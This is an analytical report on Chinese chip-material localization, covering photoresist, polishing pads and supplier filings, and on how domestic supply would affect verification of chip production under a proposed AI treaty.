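| KrF | about 3% | mid-2026 | Founder, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
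| KrF | 1–2% | not given | Hengkun, May 2025 | 300 mm wafers only |
| KrF and ArF | under 1% | not given | TrendForce, February 2026 | not defined |
| G5 wet chemicals | under 30% | not given | CFi, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
| High-purity hydrogen peroxide | over 40% | 2025 | Crystal Clear's annual report | the company's own share |

The sources agree only on ArF photoresist, where Founder, Hengkun and WireScreen all put self-sufficiency below 1%. They disagree most about KrF photoresist, where the highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest.

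### What the market's size implies

These rates can be checked against sales using Frost & Sullivan's estimate for Dinglong, which puts China's 2025 market for chip photoresist at 7.0 billion yuan, including sales by foreign suppliers. ArF accounts for 3.5 billion, KrF for 2.4 billion, and g-line and i-line together for 1.1 billion.

Nata, one of the leading Chinese sellers of ArF resist, earned just over 20 million yuan from photoresist in 2025. Even if all of it came from ArF, Nata's share was only

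20 million / 3,500 million ≈ 0.6%

Several other Chinese companies sell small amounts, so the total could be slightly above or below 1%.

For an overall rate, each class has to count in proportion to its sales. With 1% for ArF, 15% for KrF and 30% for the older resists, Chinese companies would have sold

0.01 × 3.5 + 0.15 × 2.4 + 0.30 × 1.1 ≈ 0.73 billion yuan

or about 10% of the market. The other sources' rates give much less:

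| Source of the rates | g-line and i-line | KrF | ArF | Overall, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxiu, with 1% for ArF | 30% | 15% | 1% | 10.4% |
| Founder | 22.5% | 3% | 1% | 5.1% |
| Hengkun | 10% | 1.5% | 1% | 2.6% |

The figure in the last row is too low because it applies rates for 300 mm wafers to the whole market, but it shows how someone could arrive at WireScreen's "low single digits".

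Red Avenue's sales suggest that the association's rates, which Founder cites, are also too low or out of date. The company sold nearly 200 million yuan of chip resists in the first half of 2025, or about 400 million a year. If all Chinese companies together had only 3% of the KrF market, their KrF sales would total 72 million yuan. Red Avenue sells very little ArF resist, so at least about 300 million yuan of its annual sales would have to come from g-line and i-line resists. Those sales alone would exceed the 20–25% share that the association gives for all Chinese suppliers of those resists. The argument fails if much of Red Avenue's revenue came from products outside Frost & Sullivan's market, such as resists for packaging.

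The size of the market is uncertain too. For 2024, Frost & Sullivan estimated 5.6 billion yuan, and a broker's report that CFi summarized in August 2026 gives 5.35 billion. In *国内加快成熟制程扩产，光刻胶国产替代加速突破* ("As China expands mature-node capacity, photoresist localization accelerates"), Wu and Cheng (2024), analysts at the broker Yuanda, cite a forecast of 3.8 billion. Sales of 400 million yuan would be 7% of the largest estimate and more than 10% of the smallest.

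### Value, volume and capacity

The 10% and 15% figures for 2024 could both be right if one measures value and the other volume. Frost & Sullivan put the 2024 market at 2.6 billion yuan for ArF resists, 2.1 billion for KrF and 0.9 billion for older resists. If Chinese companies held 1%, 10% and 30% of these markets, respectively, they would have about 9% of the total by value.

Now suppose a litre of KrF resist costs twice as much as a litre of i-line resist, and a litre of ArF resist five times as much. The older resists then account for a much larger part of the volume:

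| Class | Share of value | Share of volume | Chinese share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArF | 46% | 21% | 1% |
| KrF | 38% | 43% | 10% |
| g-line and i-line | 16% | 36% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the total | 9% | 15% | |

The prices are assumptions, and Huxiu doesn't explain its 15% figure. But that figure can't be a share by value if Huxiu's other figures are right. Chinese shares of 10% in KrF and 35% in older resists would amount to about 525 million yuan in sales, while 15% of the market was 840 million. Chinese ArF sales would have had to make up the other 315 million, but Nata's ArF revenue that year was little more than 10 million.

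Discounts have a similar effect within a single class. If Chinese wafers make up half of all wafers sold but cost 60% as much as foreign ones, their share by value is 37.5%.

Estimates based on production capacity are the highest. At Dinglong's prices, the 50 tonnes Nata can produce each year would be worth roughly 90 to 590 million yuan, or 3–17% of the 2025 ArF market, but Nata's actual share was at most about 0.6%. In 2021, Nata planned to raise 150 million yuan from investors for its resist projects, about seven times what it earned from resist in 2025.

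### Which fabs and which uses

The self-sufficiency rate for 300 mm wafers is usually lower than the rate for all wafers, because Chinese resist makers started by supplying older fabs that use smaller wafers. According to Hengkun's reply, only about 60% of Red Avenue's sales to chipmakers and similar users came from customers with 200 mm or 300 mm wafers. A count that covers every fab therefore includes many Red Avenue sales that don't help an advanced fab.

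Even among 300 mm fabs, the type of resist needed depends on the process node. Founder estimates that chips at 130nm to 90nm use i-line resist on about 20 layers, more than half of the total. A 7nm process uses immersion ArF resist on more than 35 layers. A mature fab can therefore buy much of its resist in China while an advanced fab can't.

Many articles also count chip resists together with resists for displays and circuit boards. Aisen, a Chinese supplier of chip and packaging chemicals, wrote in its 2024 annual report summary that Chinese production is concentrated in resists for circuit boards and liquid-crystal displays, while foreign companies still lead in resists for chips and OLED displays. Wu and Cheng put the world market for all photoresists at around $10 billion, about three times the market for chip resists. If Chinese companies supplied 10% of the chip resists and half of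 the other two-thirds of the market, their combined share would be about 37%.

The August report in CFi shows how this can mislead. It says in a single sentence that replacement is "basically" complete for circuit-board resists and for g-line and i-line resists. But *光刻胶材料攻坚* ("Tackling photoresist materials"), a broker's report of December 2024, found that China still made little high-end dry film even for circuit boards. No other estimate above puts g-line and i-line resists close to complete replacement. The CFi report may mean that a Chinese product exists for most uses, not that fabs are buying it.

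### When a Japanese company makes it in Jiangsu

Foreign-owned plants in China make it harder to define which products count as Chinese. Nissan Chemical, a Japanese company with nearly half of the world market for antireflective coatings, plans to make them and other lithography materials in Jiangsu province by 2030. It set up a wholly owned subsidiary in September 2026 and will spend about 10 billion yen ($62 million), according to 凤凰网's *日产化学投100亿日元在中国建厂，2030年量产本土光刻材料* (2026) ("Nissan Chemical to spend 10 billion yen on a plant in China, with local production of lithography materials by 2030"), which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Until now the company has supplied China mainly from Japan and South Korea.

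Suppose Nissan Chemical has half of the Chinese market for bottom antireflective coatings, as it does worldwide, and Chinese companies have the 2% at the top of Hengkun's range. If Nissan then moves half of its Chinese sales to the new plant, the localization rate depends entirely on the definition:

| What counts as Chinese | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a Chinese-owned company | 2% | 2% |
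| Made in China | 2% | 27% |

Imports would fall by an amount equal to a quarter of the market, even though no Chinese company would have learned to make anything new and the plant might import its resins.

Nissan Chemical's plans limit how much independence the plant would give China. The company expects to make only materials for mature chips there, because governments are watching exports related to advanced chips more closely. It will hire local staff but coordinate production with its Japanese plants, so that the Chinese plant doesn't hold all the important commercial information. If Japan ordered the company to stop, Chinese managers might be able to keep the plant running for a while, but they would probably lack the knowledge to develop its next product.

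The company's head of semiconductor materials sales said the company was increasingly worried that Chinese competitors would replace it. Localization by Chinese companies is therefore one reason for the foreign plant. The plant could also slow them, since a fab that can buy a proven Japanese coating from a nearby factory has less reason to test a Chinese one.

Other foreign companies are doing the same. BASF signed an agreement for a new plant in Nanjing, according to Gasgoo's *BASF to Build New Electronic Materials Production Base in Nanjing* (2026). Asahi Yukizai, a Japanese maker of base resins for photoresists, announced a plant in Nantong to triple its capacity, according to TipRanks' *Asahi Yukizai to Build New Electronic Material Plant in China*. A Chinese resist maker that buys resin from the Nantong plant could truthfully call the resin locally made.

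Counting by the seller's nationality causes the opposite error. According to Hengkun's 2025 annual report summary, the company earned 86.66% of its main revenue from products it made and the rest from reselling foreign products. Partnerships are even harder to classify. The broker's note *科华杜邦战略合作，加速光刻胶国产替代* (2021) ("Kempur and DuPont team up to speed photoresist localization") reports that Kempur, a Red Avenue subsidiary, agreed with DuPont in 2021 to jointly supply lithography materials to Chinese chipmakers.

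### Who gains from a high or low number

Low self-sufficiency rates help brokers promote shares in Chinese resist makers, as they do with wet chemicals. Founder's note suggests six companies for investors to watch, including Red Avenue, Dinglong and Nata. The August report in CFi promotes Jiaxian, which makes an ingredient for KrF resist. Founder took its numbers from an industry association, but it had little reason to look for newer and higher ones.

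News of a possible shortage can raise share prices too. During rumours of a Japanese cut-off in November 2025, shares in Nata rose 11.1% and those in Red Avenue 14.1% in four trading days, according to Asia Times. Guofeng New Materials, another company that traders associated with photoresist, gained 46.5%.

High rates suit people who want to show that sanctions have failed. Huxiu's column argues that Japan doesn't dare cut off photoresist, and its figures are the highest in the table for every class it covers. Manufacturers also like high rates for their own products. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems come from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If that percentage is based on the number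 of components, the rest could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

A source's motive is a reason to check how a number is defined and whether several reports share one origin, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. TrendForce attributes a 5% self-supply rate for KrF to *Commercial Times*. Shortly before, Asia Times had reported the same figure from a columnist writing under the name "Diudiu", so the two reports may be repeating one estimate.

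### Targets that can now be checked

The claim that China was aiming to supply 40% of its own photoresist in 2026 also comes from a pseudonymous columnist, "Kong Yiji", who is based in Zhejiang province. TrendForce took the figure from Asia Times, which quoted him and mentions no official plan.

The 40% target was almost certainly unachievable by value. Frost & Sullivan expects the market to be worth 8.6 billion yuan in 2026, so 40% would be 3.4 billion yuan, nearly five times the higher estimate of Chinese companies' sales in 2025. If these companies still sold almost no ArF resist, they would need about 84% of the market for all other resists to reach the target.

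China did better against an official target for chipmaking tools. Gao, in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, reports that Chinese tools made up 35% of the equipment used in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes the figure as a share of tools installed at fabs in China and gives about 25% for the year before. This is evidence that Beijing's targets can be realistic. But a fab can meet a target for all tools by buying Chinese etchers and cleaning machines while still importing its best lithography machines.

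Self-sufficiency in photoresist also fell far short of the 70% target that *Made in China 2025* set for key basic materials by 2025, although it covered all manufacturing.

Earlier estimates also give a rough idea of how fast localization has progressed. Zheshang Securities (2022) wrote in *光刻胶* ("Photoresist") that China relied on Japan and the United States for 90% of its chip resist. Chinese companies therefore had at most 10%, and less if some came from South Korea or Europe. If they had 5–10% by value three years later, progress was slower than the steady announcements of new products suggest. Huxiu reports a faster rise, from about 5% to 15% in five years. At that rate of 2 percentage points a year, the share would not reach 90% until about 2062. Localization rarely follows a straight line, so this is a poor forecast, but it shows how much faster progress would have to become.

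### What the forecasts leave out

The forecasts that are still open differ mainly in which products they require China to make:

| Forecast or target | ArF resist | EUV resist | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| China makes 75% of its chips by 2030 | can be imported | can be imported | can be imported |
| Huawei's founder wants 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 | not specified | not specified | not specified |
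| Xuzhou B&C makes core resist materials for advanced nodes by about 2031 | needed | unclear | B&C makes its own |
| Founder expects faster localization, with no date | has to move from tests to volume sales | not discussed | need a breakthrough |
| UBS expects Japanese resist makers to keep their lead until at least 2030 | Japan stays ahead | a growing source of Japan's lead | not discussed |

The 75% target, which 凤凰网 reports alongside a rate of 14% in 2015, is for chips, so chips from a Shanghai fab that uses only Japanese photoresist would still count toward it.

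UBS's forecast in *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market* dates from about 2022 and has held up so far. The bank bases it partly on EUV, because each new generation of logic chips uses EUV resist on more layers. The forecast is compatible with a lot of localization, since Japanese companies could stay ahead in EUV through 2030 while Chinese companies took over most of the KrF market at home.

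Optimists often leave EUV out because Chinese fabs don't need it yet. An article carried by BCCCI quotes an industry source saying that the resist China needs "isn't at the EUV" level. In the same article, He Hui of the research firm Omdia suggests that China could import from South Korea or elsewhere if Japan cut off supplies. China would then be independent of Japan but still not self-sufficient.

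Frost & Sullivan's estimate of the Chinese market has no category for EUV resist. By that measure, China could reach 100% self-sufficiency without being able to make EUV resist. If Chinese fabs then adopted EUV machines and had to import the resist, this technical advance would lower the localization rate.

Forecasts also often leave out raw materials. Founder says China still imports most of the raw materials for its lithography products, but a forecast based on finished resist would count resist made from them as domestic.

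### Why the last few percent may take longest

Chinese companies can't supply much more than half of the market without ArF resists. KrF, g-line and i-line resists made up half of spending in 2025, and Frost & Sullivan expects them to make up only 46% in 2030. If Chinese companies kept the same share of each class (30%, 15% and 1%), their overall share would fall from 10.4% to 9.2% by 2030 because fabs would buy relatively more ArF.

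The last products also sell in small volumes and are expensive to develop. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month uses about 1,200 litres a year of the resist for one layer, on the earlier assumption of 2 millilitres a coat. At Dinglong's prices, that brings in 2 to 14 million yuan. Qualification can take as long as five years, according to the CFi report. A Japanese company that already sells such a resist has recovered much of its development cost, while a Chinese one has to pay for development before it earns anything. The Chinese company will start with the layers that have the largest sales, unless a customer or the state pays for the others.

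Fabs can make the easier replacements simpler by adjusting their own processes. Founder reports that leading Chinese logic and memory makers are doing this to suit local resists. *Progress and Challenges of Lithographic Materials for Multi-patterning Process*, a review in a Chinese journal, notes that multipatterning makes greater demands on lithography materials. Fabs therefore have less freedom to make such adjustments on the finest layers.

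The most advanced products also keep changing. Digital Today reports that South Korean chipmakers again depend on Japan for the newest processes, despite the localization that followed Japan's 2019 restrictions. China might avoid this for a time if export controls kept its fabs at 7nm or 5nm, because the requirements its suppliers had to meet would change more slowly.

A fab also has little reason to replace its last foreign materials while it can still buy them, because the saving is small compared with the risk to its yield. The last few percent may therefore remain foreign long after Chinese companies can make most of them, unless a ban forces the change.

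## What can the filings of Chinese suppliers reveal about chip factories?

Filings by listed Chinese suppliers show roughly how much the largest fabs buy from them and how quickly those purchases are growing. The filings are a poor guide to how many wafers a fab makes. Estimates based on Dinglong's polishing pad sales can range from under 200,000 to 8 million wafers a month, depending on the assumptions.

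### What companies disclose

| Document | Example | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Anji, 2019 | SMIC's share of sales, stages of customer testing |
| Annual report | Dinglong, 2025 | sales by product, capacity, largest customers and suppliers |
| Reply to an exchange inquiry | NSIG, July 2026 | changes in price and cost per wafer |
| Report on the use of raised money | Dinglong, 2025 | spending on new projects |
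| Sustainability report | Dinglong, 2025 | emissions, waste, water and energy |

Annual reports are the most useful filings because they come out regularly and an auditor checks the accounts. Dinglong's 2025 annual report lists polishing-pad sales of 1.091 billion yuan, up 52% from 2024. The company puts the capacity of its hard-pad lines in Wuhan at about 50,000 pads a month by the end of March 2026. It also reports that several of its ceria slurries are near the end of customer tests. Chinese fabs probably still import some of their ceria slurry, so a first order would be worth watching for.

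Subtraction can put a limit on figures that a company leaves out. Dinglong gives no sales figure for photoresist, but its chip and display business brought in 2,086 million yuan. Taking away pads, slurries and cleaning liquids, display materials and packaging materials leaves

2,086 − 1,091 − 294 − 544 − 12 = 145 million yuan

for photoresist and printer chips together, so resist sales must have been lower than that.

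Companies also have to report how they spend money raised from investors. By the end of 2025, Dinglong had spent 609 million of the 897 million yuan it raised from a bond issue that April, according to its report on the proceeds. Reports like this let outsiders follow a project before it has any sales.

A fab's environmental impact assessment could reveal more than its suppliers' accounts. A company needs one to build a fab or chemical plant in China, and it normally lists the planned output, the main equipment and the yearly use of each raw material. But the public version can omit commercial and state secrets, and it describes planned rather than actual production. Sustainability reports cover actual operations, but Dinglong's covers the company and all its subsidiaries, including the printer businesses, so the group totals reveal little about any one plant.

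### Putting names to numbered customers

Dinglong's annual report identifies its five largest customers only by number. The filing for its planned Hong Kong listing gives each large customer's home city and business, and some of the amounts in the two documents match. "Customer 2" spent 184,189,270 yuan in 2025, the same amount as a Shenzhen display maker that is probably Tianma. "Supplier 4" is the Taiwanese company that sells pad materials to Dinglong.

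The identity of "Customer 1" is less certain. It spent 398 million yuan, while the Wuhan memory maker (YMTC) spent 467 million by the Hong Kong count. Dinglong may have combined several YMTC companies in one count and not in the other. If so, other companies in the group spent the remaining 70 million yuan or so, and they might run separate plants.

The Hong Kong exchange and securities regulator require applicants to publish their draft prospectuses, according to the cover notice on one Chinese company's draft, Shenzhen Chuangzhi Semi-link Technology's *Application Proof*. Applicants also describe customers that supply them. Dinglong buys printer chips from a Shanghai foundry that must be Hua Hong, so it disclosed that this foundry accounted for 1.5% of its 2025 revenue, or about 37 million yuan, up from about 5 million in 2023. The foundry was too small a customer to appear in Dinglong's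 top five.

### From pad sales to wafers

Dinglong's pads cost between 300 and 6,000 yuan each. With sales of 1.091 billion yuan, that range alone would allow for anything from 180,000 to 3.6 million pads. Two other figures narrow it. The company shipped more than 400,000 pads in 2025, and its monthly sales passed 40,000 for the first time that year, so the total was probably not much above 480,000. The average price was therefore about 2,300 to 2,700 yuan. At 2,500 yuan,

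1.091 billion / 2,500 ≈ 436,000 pads

Dinglong doesn't publish how long its pads last. If fabs polished 1,000 wafers on each pad before replacing it, Dinglong's pads made 436 million polishing passes.

Fabs flatten a wafer "dozens of times", according to CSET, the Georgetown research center. Anji's range of about 10 to more than 30 steps is more precise, so assume an average of 20. Many polishing machines also move the wafer across two or three pads within one step, so assume two. Each wafer then makes 40 passes:

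436 million / 40 = 10.9 million wafers a year

or about 910,000 a month. This is how many wafers Dinglong's pads could have polished if the fabs had used no others. In reality a wafer may meet a Dinglong pad at one step and an American pad at the next. Dinglong has 38.5% of the Chinese pad market by value, so all suppliers' pads together would have polished about 2.4 million wafers a month.

That looks reasonable beside China's consumption of roughly 3 million 300 mm wafers a month, though some pads go to fabs that use smaller wafers. But the match is partly luck, because other plausible assumptions give very different results:

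| Assumption changed | Low case | High case | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pads sold | 400,000 | 480,000 | 830,000 to 1.0 million |
| Wafers per pad | 500 | 2,000 | 450,000 to 1.8 million |
| Polishing steps per wafer | 30 | 10 | 610,000 to 1.8 million |
| Pads per step | 3 | 1 | 610,000 to 1.8 million |
| All four | | | 185,000 to 8.0 million |

The highest result is 43 times the lowest. The highest is impossible because it exceeds China's total use of 300 mm wafers, but nothing in Dinglong's accounts rules out the lowest. Pad lifetime is the most useful figure to find, and Dinglong and its customers surely know it.

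A small fab would be invisible in these sales. On the same assumptions, but with 30 steps, an advanced fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month needs

10,000 × 12 × 30 × 2 / 1,000 = 7,200 pads a year

which cost about 18 million yuan. Dinglong's pad sales grew by 375 million yuan in 2025 alone.

### What several suppliers can show together

Growth rates are more useful than totals because a pad's lifetime and the number of polishing steps change slowly, so they largely cancel out when purchases are compared over time. In the first four months of 2026, monthly purchases from Dinglong were above their 2025 average by 27% at YMTC, 33% at SMIC and 51% at CXMT. Dinglong's total polishing sales rose 33%. CXMT was therefore either expanding faster than the others or moving more of its orders to Dinglong.

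Dinglong's figures don't show how much of the growth in its sales to YMTC came from higher output at YMTC and how much from a larger share of YMTC's orders. YMTC bought 2.3 times as much from Dinglong in 2025 as in 2023, but Dinglong's share of the Chinese polishing market roughly doubled over the same period. If its share of YMTC's orders also doubled, YMTC's total purchases of polishing materials grew by only about 15%, rather than the 130% that Dinglong's sales alone would suggest.

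Qnity's sales to YMTC would help explain the rise in Dinglong's. If YMTC was just replacing American pads with Dinglong's, Qnity's sales should have fallen by about as much as Dinglong's rose. If both companies sold more to YMTC, it was probably processing more wafers or polishing each one more often.

Filings from more Chinese suppliers provide limited extra evidence about a fab's output, because localization raises all of their sales at once. If a fab reports flat output while its purchases of Chinese pads, slurry, acid and wafers all rise by half, it may be replacing imports. A similar rise in its combined purchases from Chinese and foreign suppliers would be much stronger evidence that the reported output is wrong, although the fab could still be stockpiling.

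Comparing several suppliers' filings can also help date a fab's start. Dinglong's sales to YMTC began in 2019, but YMTC was already among Anji's five largest customers between 2016 and 2018. A first sale shows only that the fab was at least running tests by then, so the earliest first sale gives the best estimate. Filings from bulk gas companies may give the earliest sign, because their plants beside the fab have to be ready before it starts production.

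### Analyses of company reports

Published work of this kind has mostly dealt with machines. CSET used sales that toolmakers reported to the research firm TechInsights and found that China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to the Tianjin company Hwatsing. The data don't record where each machine went, so they can't be used to estimate purchases by Chinese fabs. But Hwatsing named SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT as users of its tools in its 2024 annual report. The United States had put Hwatsing on the Entity List in December 2024, so the company may have felt it had less to lose by naming them.

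Patel and colleagues combined company reports, ownership links and satellite images to map a network of fabs around Huawei. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They used the ownership links and images to work out which buildings belonged together, because sales figures alone could not show this.

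No one seems to have published an estimate of a Chinese fab's wafer output based on its materials suppliers' filings. The pad calculation suggests why, though an analyst who knew one fab's true output could use that figure to calibrate estimates for other fabs.

### What the filings leave out

Companies combine most of their smaller customers in their filings. YMTC, SMIC and CXMT accounted for about 68% of Dinglong's polishing sales in 2025. Dinglong gives almost no breakdown of the remaining 440 million yuan, which came from all other buyers of its pads, slurries and cleaning liquids. Sales volumes can be even less informative. In its annual report, Dinglong adds pads, tonnes of chemicals and printer cartridges into a single total of 130 million units.

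Private companies, such as Xuzhou B&C, a photoresist maker part-owned by Huawei's investment arm, don't have to publish accounts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei controls other companies that make materials for fabs. Such a company could supply a fab in the same network without either reporting the sale.

Suppliers also want to impress investors, and auditors check their revenue but not their descriptions of their technology. Dinglong's statement that three of its resists have reached steady volume supply is more useful than its claim to cover every process in China, because orders eventually have to show up in revenue.

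Chinese rules let listed companies withhold commercial and state secrets. Dinglong used the commercial exemption to leave out its pad subsidiary's profit but still published the subsidiary's revenue. NSIG gave the Shanghai exchange its wafer prices only as an index. Outsiders can see these gaps, but they are a weak warning sign because companies have many ordinary reasons to hide figures from competitors.

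### Does localization add evidence or remove it?

Localization has probably added to the public evidence about chip factories so far. When a factory buys polishing pads from an American company, the sale is usually reported only as part of that company's total for China or Asia. When the Chinese supplier Dinglong takes over the order, the sale may appear in its list of major customers, with an amount and a city. Chinese suppliers also have a reason to keep publishing such details while they need investors' money for new plants.

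But Beijing can restrict this evidence, and it already influences what companies write. In 2023, officials asked Chinese law firms to leave standard warnings about the country's policies out of documents for overseas share sales, according to The Standard's *Law firms told to tone down China risk disclosures for IPOs*. New rules on overseas listings also banned comments that disparage China's laws, policies or business environment. These measures concern wording rather than sales figures, but Chinese data services also reduced foreign users' access to some company records that year, reportedly in part because American think tanks had been using public Chinese sources to study sensitive technology.

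If Beijing hid all supplier accounts, investors would be unlikely to buy the suppliers' shares. It could hide a single fab with much less harm by telling suppliers to combine that fab's orders with those of other customers, or by having a private company supply it. Filings are therefore more reliable for tracking known fabs than for finding one the government wants to hide.

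## Would a fully domestic materials base end input-based verification?

A fully domestic materials base would end the use of import records to find undeclared fabs. This method is already weak in China, because lawful fabs there buy far more material than a small undeclared fab would need. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could check Chinese suppliers instead. If it stayed out, other governments would lose some useful records and depend more on satellites, informants and the few inputs that still crossed the border.

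### What published proposals rely on

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty follow finished chips, not the materials that go into them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into categories. These are the ones closest to chip production:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of where chips are | 7 of 8 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 |
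| Inspections of fabs | 3 of 8 |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 of 8 |

Their list has no separate category for materials, though at least three of the eight proposals mention inputs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for unexplained movements of AI hardware and raw materials. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start tracking raw materials and parts within one to three years, but doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China that would monitor "key inputs to chip production", a phrase that could cover materials.

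In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) proposes looking for undeclared fabs by monitoring fab suppliers' sales, using satellites, and inspecting suspicious sites. Barnett and colleagues, who include silicon wafers among the inputs to restrict, rate the readiness of equipment and materials controls as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. They rate the readiness of monitoring for new fab construction as high.

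These proposals treat materials briefly. They pay little attention to whether the supplies for one undeclared fab would stand out from everyone else's.

### The case that localization ends the method

An undeclared fab that bought everything from Chinese companies would leave records only in China, where the government could alter them or order the companies to keep quiet. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture of chips as the way to avoid detection through customs data. The same reasoning applies to the materials used to make chips.

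If China made all its own chip materials, an undeclared fab there could buy from the open supply chain that serves dozens of lawful fabs. A resist maker with many customers would hardly notice one more. The fab therefore wouldn't need a covert supply chain, which Scher and Thiergart judge, probably rightly, would be very difficult to build.

Other governments would also lose access to what foreign suppliers' engineers learn inside Chinese fabs. These engineers help fabs adjust a resist or a slurry, and in the process learn which processes a fab runs and how busy it is. A Chinese engineer doing the same job could still become an informant, but at much greater personal risk.

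This argument is correct about import records. It overstates the loss if those records could not have revealed the fab in the first place.

### The least replaceable input

Imports can limit a country's hidden chip production only through an input that fabs can't do without and can't get at home. For any single input,

hidden output ≤ (imports + domestic supply + stocks used) / use per wafer − declared output

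Every wafer needs all the essential inputs, so the input that gives the lowest answer sets the limit.

Take a hypothetical country whose declared fabs process 100,000 advanced wafers a month. Outsiders know its imports but can only guess how much its own suppliers could make. The table expresses each supply as the number of wafers it would be enough for, and ignores stocks:

| Input | Imports | Most that domestic suppliers could provide | Most hidden output |
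|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | 0 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Silicon wafers | 40,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| Resist for the finest layers | 103,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The resist limits hidden output to 3,000 wafers a month, and the other two inputs don't lower that limit. If this resist accounts for 1% of spending on materials, the country's average localization rate rises by only one percentage point when a domestic company learns to make enough of it, but the limit on hidden output rises to 100,000 wafers a month. Localizing the acid might have raised the average by ten points without changing the limit.

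An average localization rate, whether 50% or 90%, is almost no help in judging whether input-based verification would work. Inspectors would need to know which essential input has the smallest domestic supply and whether fabs can replace it with something else.

Immersion ArF resist for the finest layers is probably the best input to monitor in China today. Chinese companies sell little or none of it, and it spoils too quickly for a fab to rely on stockpiles for long. Once Chinese companies supplied the resist, its imported ingredients would be a poorer signal because they weigh so little and many keep longer.

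### How lawful demand hides a small fab

Consider an undeclared fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month. Suppose each wafer yields 20 working AI processors, and each processor has a third of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the 2022 chip that this literature uses as its unit. In a year the fab makes

1,000 × 12 × 20 / 3 = 80,000 H100-equivalents

This would be a serious violation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and the fab could make enough chips for one that size in six or seven weeks. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, and the chips from three wafers would be enough to exceed that limit.

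The fab's purchases would still be tiny beside China's. It would use about 0.03% of the roughly 3 million 300 mm wafers that Chinese fabs consume each month. Its share of the ArF resist would be larger, but not by much. If each wafer needs 60 coats of 2 millilitres, the fab uses

1,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.002 = 1,440 litres a year

At 45,000 yuan a gallon, the top of the range for Dinglong's resists, this costs about 17 million yuan, or 0.5% of what fabs in China spent on ArF resist in 2025. Frost & Sullivan estimates that this spending grew by 900 million yuan from 2024 to 2025, which is equivalent to adding one such fab's purchases every week.

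Exporters' records are better than national totals because they name the customer. An undeclared fab would have to get its resist under another buyer's name, and inspectors could look for a buyer whose purchases exceeded its needs. But they would have to know those needs precisely, which is hard because fabs waste some resist, use some on test wafers and change their recipes. If declared fabs process 50,000 advanced wafers a month and inspectors can estimate their resist use only to within 5%, they can't distinguish 2,500 hidden wafers a month from ordinary error. To find 1,000, they would need an error below 2%.

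Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and give off radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Nobody has shown that inspectors could reach a comparable standard for photoresist.

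### Tools, spare parts and packaging film

Even if all its chemicals and wafers were Chinese, an undeclared fab might still need imports. China will keep importing a few raw materials, such as helium, but most of these are either common in other industries or needed in very small amounts. Machines and their parts are more specific to chipmaking.

A foreign lithography machine is easy to notice only once, when it enters the country. China already has many immersion scanners, and the hypothetical fab would not need many more. At 60 immersion exposures per wafer, the fab would make 720,000 passes a year, less than a third of the American Enterprise Institute's theoretical maximum for a single machine. Tracking new scanner imports therefore provides little information about how existing scanners are used.

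China is also localizing its chipmaking tools, which made up either 21% or 35% of the equipment that fabs in China used in 2025, depending on the count. If Chinese machines are cheaper, their share of machines installed will be higher than their share of spending, which may explain part of the difference. Neither percentage is much use for assessing verification, for the same reason that an average for materials isn't.

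Spare parts are a better signal than whole machines because fabs keep needing them. The lasers in ArF scanners contain components that wear out with use, and pumps, valves and sensors fail. A toolmaker often knows which machine a part is for. If a fab ordered parts for a scanner that is supposed to be idle, or wore parts out faster than its declared output would explain, inspectors would have something specific to ask about. Parts suppliers could miss a fab that repaired components locally or took them from other machines, and Chinese companies are trying to make more of these parts.

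Governments can't easily monitor China's chipmaking capacity through the same inputs they restrict to limit it. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing tools would hurt Chinese fabs, but they would also send home the foreign engineers who see the machines and end many of the lawful orders that leave records. They would also give Chinese companies more reason to make the parts themselves.

In packaging, the step after fabrication, a large processor is mounted on a substrate, a small board with many layers of fine wiring that connects the chip to the rest of the computer. The insulation between those layers is usually a film made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto, which has about 95% of the market. Most other materials that go into an AI chip depend less on a single seller.

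This makes Ajinomoto's sales records valuable, but they would not necessarily expose an undeclared fab. The film is bought by substrate makers, not fabs, and they also use it for ordinary computer and server processors. If the hypothetical fab's 20,000 chips a month each needed a 50 cm² substrate with 16 layers of film, they would use 1,600 square metres of film a month, about the area of six tennis courts. Rival films, which make up the other 5% of the market, might be inadequate for the whole industry but still be enough for one small producer willing to accept more defects.

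AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory may be a more useful bottleneck than film because each package contains several stacks and fewer other products use them. It will be less useful if the Chinese memory maker CXMT succeeds in mass-producing high-bandwidth memory.

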